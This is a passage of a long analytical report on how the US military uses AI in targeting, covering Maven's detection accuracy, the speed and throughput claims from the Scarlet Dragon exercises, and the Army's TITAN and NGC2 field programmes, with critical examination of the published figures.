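The card now goes to the commander or an officer authorised by the commander to approve this kind of target. The software shows the location, the attached images and intelligence, and the proposed weapon. The approver can open the original image and question the analyst, or can rely on the judgment of those who moved the card to this stage. According to Palantir's brochure, users set the approvals required "on sensitive targets or in sensitive contexts", so the number of people who must agree depends on the unit's rules and how it has configured the software.

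After a target is approved, software can send the order directly to the weapon. A Palantir representative told Rozouvan, for *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, that the platform can, for example, send a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot may never see the satellite image that began the process. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt "to the extent that [the military] wants to automate targeting", within the law. Both were describing Palantir's platform in general, and American units may keep more steps.

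Finally, a satellite or drone photographs the site again. The damage panel in the demonstration listed "destroyed", "functionally destroyed" and "no collateral damage", each with "greater than 95 percent" beside it, presumably a level of confidence. "No collateral damage" is harder to confirm from the air than "destroyed", because a burnt-out truck is visible but fragments may have killed someone under an intact roof. Manson's account of the wrecked tanks suggests that in 2022 Maven's models could not reliably tell even whether a target had been destroyed.

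### Does Maven perform four of the six steps?

People often say that Maven performs four of the six steps in the kill chain. *Project Maven*, an essay on a personal website, starts from the premise that software has automated four of the six and argues that this spreads responsibility for a strike across designers, buyers and commanders. The six steps are presumably those in Probasco: identify, locate, filter, prioritise, assign and fire.

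The number is plausible if "perform" means that software gives a first answer and a person accepts or changes it. The models propose what an object is and where it is, the board helps rank targets, and the recommender proposes a weapon, which makes four. But by the same standard the software would have a part in all six, because it also flags no-strike entries during filtering and sends the order for firing.

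If "perform" means completing a step without human help, four steps is too many. An analyst is supposed to confirm the identification, a commander sets the priorities, and a user accepts the weapon. Locating an object is the closest to automatic, because the software can calculate coordinates from the position of a box in an image, but NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists automating the "geolocation accuracy of detections" as an objective.

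The count also gives each step equal weight, although software contributes least to the filter step, where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians. Because units configure their own approvals, people can end up doing less of the work in the other steps even if the models don't change.

### How the models learn and why they fail

Engineers train a detection model on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. A single Maven model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. The model produces its own boxes, and a training program measures how far they differ from the human ones and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, engineers test the model on images they kept out of training.

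Good labels are hard to get. Project Maven first relied on volunteers from the military services, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them. Commercial firms did better, though to varying degrees. NGA has a labelling contract worth $700 million, and Manson told The Wire China that problems with labels persist.

Even with perfectly labelled images, training doesn't force a model to rely on the object alone. If almost every vehicle in the collection is on pale sand, the model may learn to depend on the contrast between dark vehicles and sand. The test images usually come from the same places, so the model does well in the test but fails elsewhere.

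Maven's models repeatedly did worse in new conditions. Models that were right about 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle. In Ukraine, with snow on the ground and Russian tanks to detect, scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The corps collected new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv, and companies retrained their models on them. Scores rose again, but this took time. Commanders most want fast targeting in the first days of a war, when the models are least likely to have been trained on images of the enemy's equipment in local conditions.

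Users can sometimes notice a failure themselves. Probasco reports that soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed that performance declined when the weather changed and worked with the developers to correct it. Operators also switched off models whose accuracy had dropped. This kind of monitoring is useful against a large and sudden decline, but it is probably much less effective when a model has trouble with only one rare type of vehicle, or when users accept detections too quickly to notice a pattern.

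Decoys cause a different kind of error from snow, which makes a real tank look unlike the training images. A good decoy closely resembles those images, so a model may give it a high score because it has learned its task well. More pictures of real tanks will not solve this. Analysts need another sensor, such as an infrared camera that can detect a warm engine, or a history of the site that shows whether the vehicle ever moves. An enemy can respond by heating the decoy or towing it around.

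### Accuracy figures

In the best-known comparison, reported in Manson's Bloomberg article of February 2024, people in the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and around 30 percent in snow. These figures are now historical and cover one type of object and one generation of models. They also don't measure the model's main advantage, its ability to search far more ground than a person.

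A single accuracy percentage is ambiguous. Engineers usually report both recall, the share of real objects that the model finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. Suppose there are 100 tanks in an area and a model draws 120 boxes, of which 60 contain tanks. Its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 50 percent. Enemy tanks survive when recall is low, while low precision means that analysts must reject many false detections, and any they fail to reject may become targets.

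Precision can be very low when a model searches a large area for something rare. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it was in use in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would yield 10,000 false detections. If the area contained 100 launchers and the model found all of them, about 99 percent of its detections would still be wrong. An analyst who spent five seconds on each false detection would need almost 14 hours to reject them all. A unit can reduce false detections by raising the threshold, searching a smaller area or requiring a second sensor to agree, but each option makes the unit more likely to miss a real launcher.

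More recent statements are more favourable and less precise. NGA's web page says Maven has already helped commands improve accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no percentages and doesn't name the objects or conditions. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that advanced AI can sift through data faster and "often more accurately" than any analyst alone, also without giving figures. In 2026 Manson gave a less favourable account of models trained to recognise Chinese vessels. One had done well enough for officials to show it to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but overall accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be", and a drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera could interfere with tracking.

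These accounts are compatible if the models now match people on common objects in clear images and do worse at sea or on unfamiliar equipment. There is also good evidence that a model can notice something faster than a person. An analyst watching video before a planned drone strike took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd who had walked into view. When the Maven team later ran a model on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is a single case, and the programme's supporters may have had reason to remember it, but it shows how detection software could prevent a strike as well as speed one up.

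The models have probably improved a great deal since 2022, but nobody has published a newer comparison to replace the 84 and 60 percent figures. Manson says the Maven team struggled to compare models with people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The most informative figure would be the error rate of analysts and models working together, since that is how units use them. That rate could be lower than either's alone, or close to the model's if analysts accept nearly all of its output.

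### What language models add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added to MSS later. They can search and summarise intelligence reports, answer questions in ordinary English and draft possible courses of action, but they do not draw the boxes. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, told Manson that they can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. In the launcher's case, a staff officer might ask whether similar trucks had visited the warehouse before and get an answer drawn from months of reports.

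Anthropic's model Claude was the first to do this work in MSS. Defense One describes it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate the other parts and does not directly recommend targets. President Trump ordered federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Claude within six months because of a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but it is unclear which of them MSS now uses.

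The military used these functions heavily during its 38-day air campaign against Iran. At one point, daily use of MSS reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). The Pentagon declined to give examples of the models' output. The large volume of text could mean that staff were consulting far more evidence about each target, or that they were reading summaries instead.

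Summaries can also introduce errors by leaving out an analyst's uncertainty. If an analyst writes "possible launcher, partly hidden by the roof" and a model shortens this to "launcher beside warehouse", the model has turned a detection into an identification that nobody confirmed. An officer can spot a wrong box by comparing it with the image underneath, but has to go back to the original report to discover that "possible" is missing.

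An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media describes this as a rise from about 1,000 targets processed in a day to 5,000, while *Point, click, destroy* refers to the ability to "identify and hit" 5,000, a very different achievement because it includes striking them. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, an average of roughly 340 a day, so 5,000 can at most describe capacity.

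Under the fivefold claim, a staff of the same size would have only a fifth as much working time for each target as before. They could still examine each target for as long as they used to only if that examination had taken no more than a fifth of the time, with the rest spent finding, reading and writing documents.

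## Targeting throughput and what the Scarlet Dragon exercises measured

Claims about MSS often confuse sensor-to-shooter time, throughput, staff productivity and accuracy. Sensor-to-shooter time is how long a single target takes, and throughput is how many decisions or strikes a unit completes in an hour or a day. Staff productivity is throughput divided by the number of people doing the work, and accuracy is how often the results are right. An official who calls targeting "five times faster" may mean that each target takes a fifth of the time, that the same staff handles five times as many targets, or that a fifth of the staff can do the same work.

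The average number of targets in progress at once equals throughput multiplied by the time spent on each. A unit that handles 1,000 targets an hour and takes one minute over each has about 17 in progress. If each took 743 minutes, as the first one did at Scarlet Dragon, it would have more than 12,000. Cutting the time therefore makes a high throughput easier to manage but doesn't guarantee one, because a cell may pass a target along in a minute and then need an hour to find the next. A unit can also improve its time, throughput and productivity by checking less, so none of these figures is evidence of accuracy.

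| Quantity | Published figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-to-shooter time | 743 minutes in 2020, later under one minute | A general's account of exercise trials |
| Sensor-to-shooter time (search only) | More than 320 minutes, cut to about 60 | A colonel's summary of one test |
| Sensor-to-shooter time | "Hours to minutes" | An agency director's account of one exercise |
| Staff productivity | About 20 people against more than 2,000 | An outside study that withheld the details |
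| Staff productivity | 80 targets an hour against 30 | One officer's estimate |
| Accuracy | AI 44%, analysts 85%, both together over 95% | The colonel's summary of the same test |
| Accuracy | AI about 60%, people 84% | Press report of military figures |
| Throughput | 1,000 decisions an hour | An aim |
| Throughput | 1,500 targets a day | A planning requirement |
| Throughput | 1,000 targets processed a day, then 5,000 | A journalist's account |

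### The exercises from 2020 to 2026

Scarlet Dragon began in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of the XVIII Airborne Corps's headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, according to *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025). The exercises soon progressed from basic simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets, as Probasco describes.

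The first partners from another service were Marines. For March 2021, the XVIII Airborne Corps planned to share target data among Marine F-35s, Air Force A-10s, HIMARS rocket launchers and commercial satellites (Breaking Defense, *Army AI Gets Live Fire Test Next Week*, 2021). Scarlet Dragon IV, held that October, aimed to use satellite data, including radar images, to find targets for large-scale combat (Wasserbly, *US Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' project aims to use AI, satellites for targeting*, 2021). In 2023 the Space Force and NATO members took part, and photographs in the U.S. Army's *America's Contingency Corps leverages data to advance joint force readiness* show Army and Marine crews checking HIMARS launchers in Utah.

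Scarlet Dragon was not an official Army or joint exercise at first. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, called the early rounds a "pickup game" among units that wanted to train together, according to MeriTalk (2024). The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, connected Scarlet Dragon to its own experiments in early 2023 and helped pay for the exercises and the software licences.

The corps timed the exercises to a 90-day development cycle. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's AI fires officer, gave the companies goals instead of fixed requirements. They wrote or revised their software, sometimes competing on the same task, and soldiers then tried it in an exercise, which quickly showed whether it worked. Company engineers worked alongside the soldiers, taught them the system and collected complaints. Another contractor, the MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests. The corps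 could change its procedures while the companies changed the software.

This approach is useful for improving a system, but it makes the system hard to measure because the models, data links, soldiers and scenario could all change between rounds. Wasserbly reports that the organisers meant to bring in new partners and ideas every 90 days. If targets moved through the process faster in the tenth round than in the first, the reason could be better AI, a better network or more practice. Sean Benson, the corps's senior imagery technician, praised Scarlet Dragon to St Clair for not being "an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables".

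In an exercise, unlike in war, the organisers know where they put the targets, so they can count every target that a model or an analyst missed and every false one that got through. Cogbill said the corps tested its algorithms every 90 days against a baseline from 2020 and sent them back to the companies for changes. The corps should therefore have years of accuracy figures, but it has published very few.

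Recent Scarlet Dragon exercises have covered more than targeting. Scarlet Dragon 26-1, held from 1 to 11 December 2025, tested a single data layer for connecting sensors, weapons and decision-makers, according to Sandhills Sentinel's *XVIII Airborne Corps concludes exercise Scarlet Dragon*. Rocket crews practised driving a HIMARS on and off transport aircraft and firing quickly with target data from Maven, while radars tracked helicopters and drones.

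The next exercise, in the week of 30 March 2026, added commercial data and had soldiers plan how to sustain more than 14 days of combat. It also revealed several problems in moving data to and from TITAN, the Army's new intelligence ground station, according to Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). The corps planned another exercise, 26-3, for September 2026. More than 50 companies attended an August conference to prepare that exercise's defences against drones, according to Hocson's *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (2026).

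### From 743 minutes to under one

Cogbill gave the best-known speed figure in a talk in August 2024. In the first exercise, in December 2020, soldiers and Marines used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images. The tank stood in the open at the corps's base. The system sent the tank's position to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes (almost twelve and a half hours), and Cogbill said the corps could now do it in under one minute (Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*).

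The improvement is more than 700-fold, but the corps's first attempt was much slower than the 20 minutes to an hour reported for most urgent targets in 2003, probably because people were still getting the systems to exchange data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the corps's first experiment with MSS to August 2020 and says it "did not go especially well". In the account that OODA Loop reproduces, the first AI-identified target that American soldiers struck was a decommissioned tank. These may be separate trials or conflicting accounts of the same one.

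It is also unclear what the corps timed. If the clock ran from the model's detection to the launcher's receipt of the coordinates, a time under one minute mainly shows that the digital links work. If it also covered identification and approval, people made both decisions within that minute. The word "pass" suggests the first interpretation.

An inflatable tank on a military range is an easy case because nobody has to look for civilians nearby and the crew has come there to shoot at it. Neither Army Times nor MeriTalk reports how many passes the corps timed or whether any went to the wrong place. Cogbill had joined the corps only two months before the talk, so the 2020 figure must have come from its records or from colleagues.

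A later claim is clearer about where the timing starts and stops but includes no exact times. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director of NGA, said in May 2025 that a targeting cell had cut its time "from hours to minutes — from sensing to target engagement" during a recent exercise. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) quotes him but doesn't name the unit or the exercise.

### A test of speed and accuracy together

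The best published evidence is from 2021. At an online event that October, O'Callaghan described a recent test in which AI narrowed down the data and analysts then checked its selections. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the AI alone scored 44 percent, people alone about 85 percent, and people using the AI's output to decide where to look over 95 percent. The work took about an hour, compared with more than 320 minutes before.

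These figures are older than the 60 and 84 percent that Bloomberg published in 2024, but they include a score for people and models working together, which Bloomberg's comparison lacked. People working with models were faster and more accurate than people alone. O'Callaghan explained that the analyst no longer had to look through 700 square kilometres of imagery and could instead quickly check what the computer had found. A model that is wrong more than half the time can therefore still help, provided that the analyst rejects its mistakes.

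The meaning of the scores is uncertain, however. The magazine calls the 44 percent "precision", which would mean that 56 of every 100 detections were false. O'Callaghan spoke of "our capabilities to identify what to look for", which sounds more like recall, the share of real objects found. If the 95 percent is recall, it doesn't show how many false targets the analysts accepted. The magazine also doesn't give the number of images, the number of analysts or the type of object.

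The analysts still had about an hour. The test is fairly good evidence that AI can cut a five-hour search to one hour without loss of accuracy, because analysts spent much of that search on the tedious work of looking at empty ground. It is not evidence that accuracy would stay above 95 percent if analysts had a minute or less per target. Errors would presumably rise at some point as checking time fell. Where that happens is the most useful thing the exercises could measure, but no published Scarlet Dragon result shows it.

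### Twenty people against 2,000

According to Probasco, the corps used MSS to match the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with the more than 2,000 who supported the earlier cell. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of the system's effect on productivity, and it has become the standard figure. Most of the sources that repeat it rely on the same study, so the repetition adds little support. Whitworth went further and said that the 20 could "match and even exceed" the old performance. The NGA may have had newer evidence, but the rest of that passage in the speech closely follows Probasco's wording.

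Sources disagree even on when this was achieved. CSIS says it was during the 2023 and 2024 exercises, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say it was in 2022 and cite only the original study, which gives no date.

Probasco's team had unusually good access. Between June 2023 and February 2024 they interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. The corps gave them data from MSS under an agreement with CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The team may well have seen good evidence that they could not publish.

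But the study's purpose was to explain how the corps developed MSS, and by design it omits details of how the system works in operations. It does not define "performance", give the number of targets that either group handled or compare their errors. Many of the people interviewed had built or used the system and probably wanted it to succeed, though the study also records their complaints about contractors, funding and early versions of the AI.

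The baseline is a bigger problem, because the 2003 cell itself had about 25 people and the larger figure appears to cover the whole air operations centre. The corps used a fifth fewer staff than the cell and 99 percent fewer than the centre. The right figure must be somewhere in between, because most of the centre's staff were running the rest of a very large air campaign, but the cell also depended on analysts and weapons specialists elsewhere in the building, whose work MSS partly does.

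The two groups also had different jobs. The 2003 cell had to find aircraft to strike its targets, while the corps developed MSS mainly for artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves describe planning for aircraft as "significantly more complex" than the Army's targeting cycle. The count of 20 presumably also excludes the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the people elsewhere who label images and retrain models.

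Even if the corps did match the 2003 cell, that would be an achievement in staffing and almost no evidence that the Army can reach its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Missions against the 2003 cell's targets averaged about 1.2 an hour. At that rate, twenty people would have 17 hours of combined working time for each target. At 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Counting rejected targets would raise the 2003 rate, but it would have to rise more than 800-fold to reach 1,000 an hour.

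### One thousand decisions an hour

In Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article of February 2024, a targeting officer estimated being able to sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The estimate is one user's impression, with no timed trial or count of mistakes to support it. If it is right, 13 such officers could sign off on 1,000 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 34 without it, provided they did nothing else and other people prepared every target.

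The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal, and no public account reports that an exercise has reached it. Probasco describes a vision in which firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Whitworth repeated this in nearly the same words in 2025, and neither defined "high-quality". Some writers nevertheless treat the rate as something MSS can already achieve. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* credits the software with nominating up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes, which leaves out the decisions to dismiss targets. For comparison, US forces struck just over 40 targets an hour in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, based on CSIS's total.

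The number of people needed for a given rate is easy to calculate:

reviewers needed = decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

| Time for each review | Reviewers for 1,000 decisions an hour | If two people must check each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 9 | 17 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 34 |
| 5 minutes | 84 | 167 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 334 |

The same formula also gives the time available for each decision. Twenty people have a combined 72,000 seconds in an hour, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 decisions. If two people must check each target, each person has 36 seconds per target. If one commander must approve or reject all 1,000, the commander has 3.6 seconds for each. These are upper limits, because they assume that everyone reviews targets for the whole hour. If half of the cell is busy with weapons, communications and damage assessment, the 72 seconds fall to 36.

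The aim could be much more reasonable if many candidates can be dismissed quickly. If 900 of the 1,000 candidates are obvious mistakes, such as rocks and civilian lorries, and a person can reject each in ten seconds, the rejections take 9,000 seconds. That leaves 63,000 seconds for the other 100, or ten and a half minutes each. If only 500 are obvious mistakes, the remaining 500 get a little over two minutes each. The same headline rate can therefore describe a careful process or a very hasty one. A published rate would be much more informative if it came with the share of candidates dismissed and the time spent on the targets that people approved.

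The time available for each decision also depends on how many headquarters share the work. Probasco writes of firing units in the plural, while Army Times describes the goal as helping "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions. At 1,000 decisions an hour, five cells of 20 people each would have six minutes of staff time per decision. A single cell that spent two minutes of staff time on each could complete only 600 reviews an hour, so its backlog would grow by 400 an hour. After three hours, the backlog would take two hours to clear, and many of the mobile targets in it would have moved. The staff would then have to check faster, drop targets without reviewing them or find more people.

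### Why the Army wants the rate

The main argument for speed is the number of targets in a large war. In February 2026, after a multinational exercise called Dynamic Front, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter told reporters that US forces in Europe would have to "develop, maintain custody, and pass a minimum of 1,500 targets" every 24 hours. They would also have to stop 600 to 1,200 missiles and long-range drones in that time, an estimate based on Russian attacks on Ukraine. Colonel Jeffrey Pickler called 1,500 targets a day "beyond the human scope", according to Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026).

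Pickler's claim is wrong for the final review alone. Fifteen hundred reviews a day is about 63 an hour, so 11 people on duty could spend ten minutes on each. Pickler argued more convincingly that no headquarters could hold enough people to do the earlier work of processing all the data from modern sensors. Maintaining custody, which means keeping track of a target from detection to strike, adds to that work because someone or something has to keep watching every waiting target. This workload is a good reason to automate searches and tracking, but a weaker reason to shorten the review.

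The European requirement is also far below the Army's aim of 1,000 decisions an hour, which would come to 24,000 a day, 16 times the European figure. The two numbers are consistent if staffs dismiss 15 of every 16 candidates, or if 1,000 is the rate for the busiest hour of a battle rather than the whole day.

The corps's planning schedules are another reason. O'Callaghan told Breaking Defense in 2021 that the corps used to plan strikes 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. Those schedules suited a force that chose most of its targets in advance, but the corps was turning from counterinsurgency to preparing for large battles.

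The Army also wants command posts that can survive. An enemy can find and fire at a large headquarters because of its size and the many signals it sends out, and 20 people are much easier to hide and move than 2,000. Major Brandon Rose, a planner at the corps, said after the spring 2026 exercise that reliance on data could leave the corps with "a big footprint", and that it was looking for ways to send target data that an enemy would have trouble detecting (Breaking Defense).

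A smaller staff, however, means fewer reviewers in the formula. The corps could leave some reviewers in the United States, as the Air Force did with its imagery analysts in 2003, but they could help only while their communication links worked. The corps expects an enemy to disrupt those links and was testing backup routes for its data in the same exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of such software, warn that it may create pressure to reduce the time or people for complex judgements.

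The remaining argument for speed is that the enemy may act first. If two artillery forces are hunting each other, the slower one may lose its launchers before it fires, so a pace that seems reckless when considered alone could save the soldiers working at it. The Army uses the term "decision dominance" for making well-informed decisions much faster than the enemy (U.S. Army, *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*). Its leaders have described the goal of AI in command and control as human decisions "at machine speed" (U.S. Army, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, China is experimenting with similar systems, and Ukraine and Israel already use them.

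Manson accepts that China can develop technology very quickly but thinks American officials partly invented the fear of Chinese military AI to justify their own programme. She points out in Bateman and Manson that American documents discussed military AI before Chinese ones did. This weakens the claim that the United States is only responding to competition, though the present competition is still real.

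Being faster than an opponent also requires the rest of the force to keep up. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using MSS will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply gets faster too. Rose said supply reports can be inaccurate and 18 to 24 hours old by the time they reach a headquarters like the corps. If a corps has the rockets to hit only 60 targets in an hour, it might benefit greatly from examining 1,000 and choosing the best 60, but not from approving all 1,000. With 20 people, it would also have time to examine those 60 for longer.

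## How TITAN and Next Generation Command and Control bring AI targeting to Army field units

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use of MSS in a headquarters with specialists nearby. The Army is now extending AI-assisted targeting to divisions, brigades and the crews of individual guns, mainly through two programmes. The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) is a truck-mounted ground station that turns data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors into targets for long-range weapons. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a set of radios, computers and applications that connects a division's commanders, observers and guns.

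### Targeting with a smaller staff

A corps commands several divisions, and its headquarters has enough analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers to work in shifts. A division has fewer, and a brigade, the next level down, has a small intelligence section and a few legal staff. A battalion normally has no lawyer of its own. An officer who approves a fire mission at these lower levels is less likely to have someone nearby who can question what the target is or who might be next to it.

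Brigades have shorter deadlines than corps, too. A corps fires mostly at targets well behind the front, while a brigade's howitzers often fire at guns or vehicles that are attacking the brigade's own soldiers. An enemy gun crew may drive off within minutes of firing, and taking a second look at the target can get the brigade's soldiers killed. Small units also have worse communications because they move constantly and are within range of enemy jammers, so they can't count on reaching an analyst in the United States.

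Identifying targets can be easier near the front. A forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for the artillery, may see the target and its surroundings directly, unlike someone looking at a satellite image. AI probably adds little when the observer has a clear view. It adds most when the target is out of sight, which is also when a small staff is least able to check its output.

### TITAN

The TITAN station sends "actionable targeting information directly to fires networks", according to an Army description, DVIDS's *TITAN*. In principle, this means a field unit does not have to wait for a distant headquarters to receive, process and forward satellite data.

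TITAN has two versions. The advanced one travels on the Army's larger tactical trucks and receives data directly from space sensors. The basic one fits on a Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a smaller armoured truck, and has no direct link to space, though it can get some satellite data by other routes. A unit with the basic version therefore presumably depends more on its links to other stations, which an enemy will try to jam.

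In March 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $178.4 million for ten TITAN prototypes, five of each version (Nesaw (2024), in *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype*). That October the Army had still not decided who would use TITAN or how, though officials had ruled out giving every unit the same system (DefenseScoop (2024)). Palantir delivered the first two stations under the contract, one of each version, in March 2025 (Albon (2025), in *Palantir delivers first 2 next-gen targeting systems to Army*). The 1st Multi-Domain Task Force, a unit built around long-range weapons, had already received an advanced prototype in July 2024, presumably from an earlier phase of the programme. Later in 2025 the Army and its contractors spent three months adapting TITAN to the much lighter Infantry Squad Vehicle (Minadeo (2025), in *ATI-inspired sprint yields new TITAN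 ISV prototype*).

The Army moved TITAN into production around the start of September 2026 with awards worth $192 million. Palantir received $127 million to lead the work, and Anduril, which makes drones and military software, received $65 million to build the vehicle-mounted systems and their power and cooling. The awards cover four stations of each version over 18 months, on top of nine prototypes already in use, according to *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production* (Giangreco, 2026). The average is $24 million a station, compared with about $18 million in the prototype contract, though the two contracts may cover different work. Officials had earlier estimated a total of 100 to 150 stations, so most units will probably have to rely on other units' stations for several years.

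There is little public evidence on how well TITAN works. The Army used it with surveillance jets in the 2024 round of Project Convergence, its recurring experiment with new technology (Defense One, 2024). *1st Multi-Domain Task Force (MDTF) Adopts TITAN* (Glidewell, 2024), an Army announcement of the task force's prototype, lists "accurate target identification" among its capabilities but gives no error rate. The corps had trouble moving data to and from TITAN at Scarlet Dragon in the spring of 2026, about five months before the production award.

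The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a review of major systems by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), has no separate entry for TITAN, NGC2 or MSS among its Army and department-wide programmes. The omission doesn't mean that nobody tested them, because the Army does its own testing and the report covers a year that ended before most of the NGC2 exercises. But it leaves outsiders without an independent figure for how often TITAN's software identifies targets correctly.

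### The NGC2 prototypes

The Army's older command systems each served a single function, such as fires, logistics or airspace. NGC2 replaces them with applications that draw on the same data. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, divides it into four layers:

- **Transport:** radios, satellite links and 5G networks that move data between units.
- **Infrastructure:** the computers and cloud services that store and process it.
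- **Data:** a common source that every application reads from and writes to.
- **Application:** the tools soldiers use, including those for artillery.

The data layer matters most for targeting. An observer's report of a tank becomes one record that both intelligence and artillery staff can open, so nobody has to retype it. Because the record is shared, a wrong label can also appear in every application at once without anyone having handled it.

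In July 2025, Anduril won a $99.6 million contract to lead a team, including Palantir, to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in less than a year (Defense News (2025)). The Army soon added a second prototype, led by Lockheed Martin, for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. According to GAO, the 4th Infantry Division received all four layers, while the 25th tried new software on equipment from an earlier, interim upgrade.

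In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a single data layer for both divisions, using Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Lockheed still leads the work at the 25th, but now has to install a competitor's product there.

The 4th Infantry Division uses two applications for fires. Staff manage targets in Target Workbench, Palantir software whose board and approval settings closely resemble those of MSS. The Artillery Execution Suite then sends the fire mission to the guns.

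To keep these working when links fail, the division puts computers in some of its vehicles. The main "hub" at an exercise in May 2026 was the Stryker armoured vehicle of Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander. Other vehicles, called spokes, run applications from a hub, so they don't need a connection to a distant cloud. But a hub that loses its link can only use the data it already has. If headquarters adds a shelter to the no-strike list an hour after the link fails, the officer working from that hub won't see the change.

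### From Ivy Sting to the Mojave Desert

The 4th Infantry Division used to hold an artillery exercise called Ivy Sting once a year. Ellis told a conference in August 2026 that the division had turned it into a series of five, held every other month, to test each new version of NGC2 (AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*). The 25th Infantry Division ran its own series, Lightning Surge.

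| Exercise | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting 1 | September 2025 | First live howitzer fire using NGC2 |
| Ivy Sting 4 | January–February 2026 | Six networked artillery systems instead of one |
| Lightning Surge 2 | February 2026 | Simulated howitzer mission over a private 5G network |
| Ivy Mass | May 2026 | Two brigades, under cyber and electronic attack |
| Lightning Surge 3 | May 2026 | Sensors and fires linked across Hawaii, the US mainland and the Philippines |
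| Project Convergence Capstone 6 | July 2026 | A division against a live opposing force |

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the division had not planned to fire a howitzer with the new software as early as the first Ivy Sting, but decided that everything was ready. Anduril later wrote that soldiers had fired 26 live missions with the new system alongside crews using the older one, and that the older system had delays while the new one fired "in seconds". Anduril's account of its own product is weak evidence, especially without the times for either group.

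Before a strike, the division's cell for coordinating aircraft and artillery has to make sure that no aircraft is in the way, no friendly soldiers are in danger and the weapon is ready. This used to take as long as 20 minutes, but Major Walt Ange, who runs the cell, told The Washington Times (2025) that it now took "seconds". Software suits this work because most of it is comparing positions. The result is reliable only if those positions are current, and a unit that has lost its connection may be missing from the map or shown where it was half an hour ago. The check protects aircraft and friendly troops, not civilians, so the time saved was probably not spent deciding whether the target was a proper one.

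The best figure for a whole division comes from Capstone 6, which brought some 9,000 to 10,000 people to the desert at Fort Irwin, California, in late July. Ellis said that processing took "under four minutes per target", which he called "a pretty aggressive timeline". He didn't say when the timing started or whether it included identification and approval. Four minutes is much longer than the corps's claim of under a minute for passing a target digitally, but the division was operating over a far larger area than a test range, with an opponent trying to stop it. At four minutes each, a team handling one target at a time would process about 15 an hour. To reach 1,000 an hour, the division would need to process about 67 at once.

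Ellis also reported a 60 percent increase in the volume of fires "coming at" an unnamed leader, who apparently commanded the opposing force. He credited better targeting and use of data. He gave no baseline, and the exercise included more than 90 new technologies, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to NGC2. The soldiers fired blanks, and neither Ellis nor the Army's announcement gave the number of missions that went to the wrong place.

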